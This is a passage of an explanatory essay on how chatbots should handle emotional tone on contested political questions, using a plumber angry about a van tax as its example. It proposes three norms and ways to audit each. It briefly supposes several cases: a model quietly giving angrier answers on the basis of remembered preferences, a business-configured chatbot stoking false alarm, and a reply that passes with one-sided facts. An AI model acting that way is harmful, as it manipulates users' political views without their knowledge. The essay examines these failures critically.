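A saved setting is a harder case. Suppose the plumber chose a "fiery" style in January because it made football chat more fun, and asks about the van tax in June. He agreed to the style, but probably without thinking about politics. An inferred preference is even weaker evidence of consent. OpenAI's new Spec has a section on using context such as past conversations and memories to understand what people want. If ChatGPT remembers that the plumber enjoys a rant, it could start giving him angrier answers than his neighbour gets,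 and neither of them would know. A developer could avoid this by ignoring saved and remembered styles on contested political questions unless the user asks for them again, though the change to a sober tone would occasionally jar users like the plumber.

Control by businesses differs from user control because users don't choose the tone a business sets. For example, a campaign group might build a chatbot on someone else's model and instruct it to sound alarmed about van emissions. Under Anthropic's constitution, a business can change many defaults but can't have Claude manipulate users against their own interests, such as through false urgency. It is less clear whether alarm about emissions works against users' interests, since a user who ends up supporting the tax may lose nothing or may lose £900 a year.

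### Three norms and one angry plumber

None of the developers has published a detailed norm for political tone, but it isn't hard to draft one. For each of the three candidates below, we assume that the council gave six weeks' notice of the van tax, expects it to reduce fumes near schools, will spend the money on buses, and ran out of grants for electric vans in four days.

**Match emotional intensity across political sides.** Under this norm, the plumber should get an answer about as emotional as the one given to an equally angry mother who writes that the council has let vans poison her son's school for years. An advantage is that nobody has to decide how much emotion is right. But a chatbot that tells the plumber the council is robbing him, and tells the mother that van owners are poisoning children, complies with the norm and makes both of them angrier. The norm is also only appropriate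 if both sides' situations deserve the same feeling, and a child in hospital with asthma may call for more sympathy than a bill.

To check compliance, an auditor could send many such pairs of messages and have a judge score how emotional each answer is from 0 to 10. Call the scores *A* for one political side and *B* for the other. Two averages are useful:

**lean = average of (*A* − *B*)**

**unevenness = average of |*A* − *B*|**

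The lean shows whether the model is generally more emotional with one side, but large differences in opposite directions can cancel out. If the model is 3 points more heated with conservatives about van taxes and 3 points more heated with liberals about rents, its lean is 0 and its unevenness is 3. Even a fair model will have some unevenness, because scores vary by chance. If scores for repeated answers to the same message are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, a fair model will have an unevenness of 2/√π, or about 1.1 points. The auditor should therefore send each message twice and use the difference between the two answers as a baseline.

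**Acknowledge the feeling without adopting the stance.** A reply that follows this norm might be:

> £900 is a big bill to get at six weeks' notice, and you sound furious. The council expects the tax to cut fumes near schools and will spend the money on buses. Opponents think it falls hardest on people who can't work without a van. The grants for electric vans have run out, but you could ask whether there will be more.

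This norm is probably the most useful of the three for the plumber himself, but it goes wrong when he doesn't want his mood mentioned. Some people find "you sound furious" patronizing, and a user who asks only when the payment is due needs a date. The norm can also lead to evasion. If the plumber writes that the council has taxed him twice, and the documents he pastes in confirm it, the chatbot should agree with him. Replying "I understand why you feel that way" would avoid a plain fact. The norm should therefore cover only stances on contested questions.

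An auditor could test it with four versions of the plumber's message: calm and against the tax, angry and against it, calm and for it, and angry and for it. The answers to all four should make the same claims and take the same stance, with acknowledgement mainly in the answers to the angry ones. The calm versions show whether anger changes the answers. Both sides are needed because a model that agrees with everyone would otherwise look immune to anger. A judge would have to score acknowledgement and stance separately, as the FIGS benchmark does for acknowledgement and sycophancy.

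**The chatbot should add no emotion that the facts do not support.** Under this norm, it could call the short notice "hard on people with tight budgets", since a sudden £900 bill usually is, but it could not call the tax "terrifying". The norm is close to Anthropic's rule that emotional appeals must be accurate and relevant, and to the idea that manipulation means causing feelings that don't fit the facts. Of the three norms, only this one would stop a chatbot from alarming a user who started out calm.

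The norm is hard to apply to a word like "unfair", because no fact about the van tax settles whether the tax is unfair. A developer that had its model decide would be taking a moral position, which OpenAI says it tries to avoid. The norm also limits too much emotion but not too little, so a model can always comply by sounding flat, even about something dreadful.

Checking it would require people on both sides. An auditor could ask supporters and opponents of the tax to mark every emotional word in an answer and name any fact that justifies it. If a word counts as a breach only when both groups reject it, "terrifying" is a breach but "brutal" is not, because opponents of the tax accept it. If one group's objection is enough, "brutal" is also a breach, and so may be nearly every other emotional word. The first rule is better for most purposes. It would catch fewer answers, but a developer couldn't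 dismiss them as one side's complaints.

The norms look different when applied to the same set of replies:

| Reply to the plumber | Match across sides | Acknowledge without adopting | Add no unsupported emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're right to be livid. This is daylight robbery, and they must scrap it." | Passes if the mother gets equal fury | Fails | Fails |
| A flat list of the arguments on both sides | Passes if the mother gets one too | Fails | Passes |
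| The sympathetic reply above | Passes if the mother gets equal sympathy | Passes | Passes |
| The same sympathy, then only facts that count against the tax | Passes if the mother gets equal sympathy | Passes, because it states no view | Passes |
| Fair arguments on both sides, in furious language | Passes if the mother gets equal fury | Fails if the fury is at the council | Fails |

The reply with one-sided facts passes all three tests, although it is probably the one most likely to harden the plumber's views. This is the critics' point about content, and it is why no developer should substitute these norms for a rule on balance. The norms would, however, catch the furious but balanced reply, which a content rule would allow. No experiment has yet measured how such a reply affects anyone's opinion of a tax.

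Given that uncertainty, a developer has little reason to make any of the three norms absolute. The acknowledgement norm works well as a default that the plumber can switch off by asking for just the facts. The norm against unsupported emotion could apply to the chatbot's own answers but not to speeches he asks it to write. The matching norm is more useful to an auditor than to a model, because the model is given only one side of each pair.

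OpenAI could also close the gap in its Spec by adding one sentence that requires an explicit request before its models answer contested political questions angrily. The models already need such a request before they take a side. The plumber could still get a furious answer by asking for one, but the model would not give him one just because he was furious.
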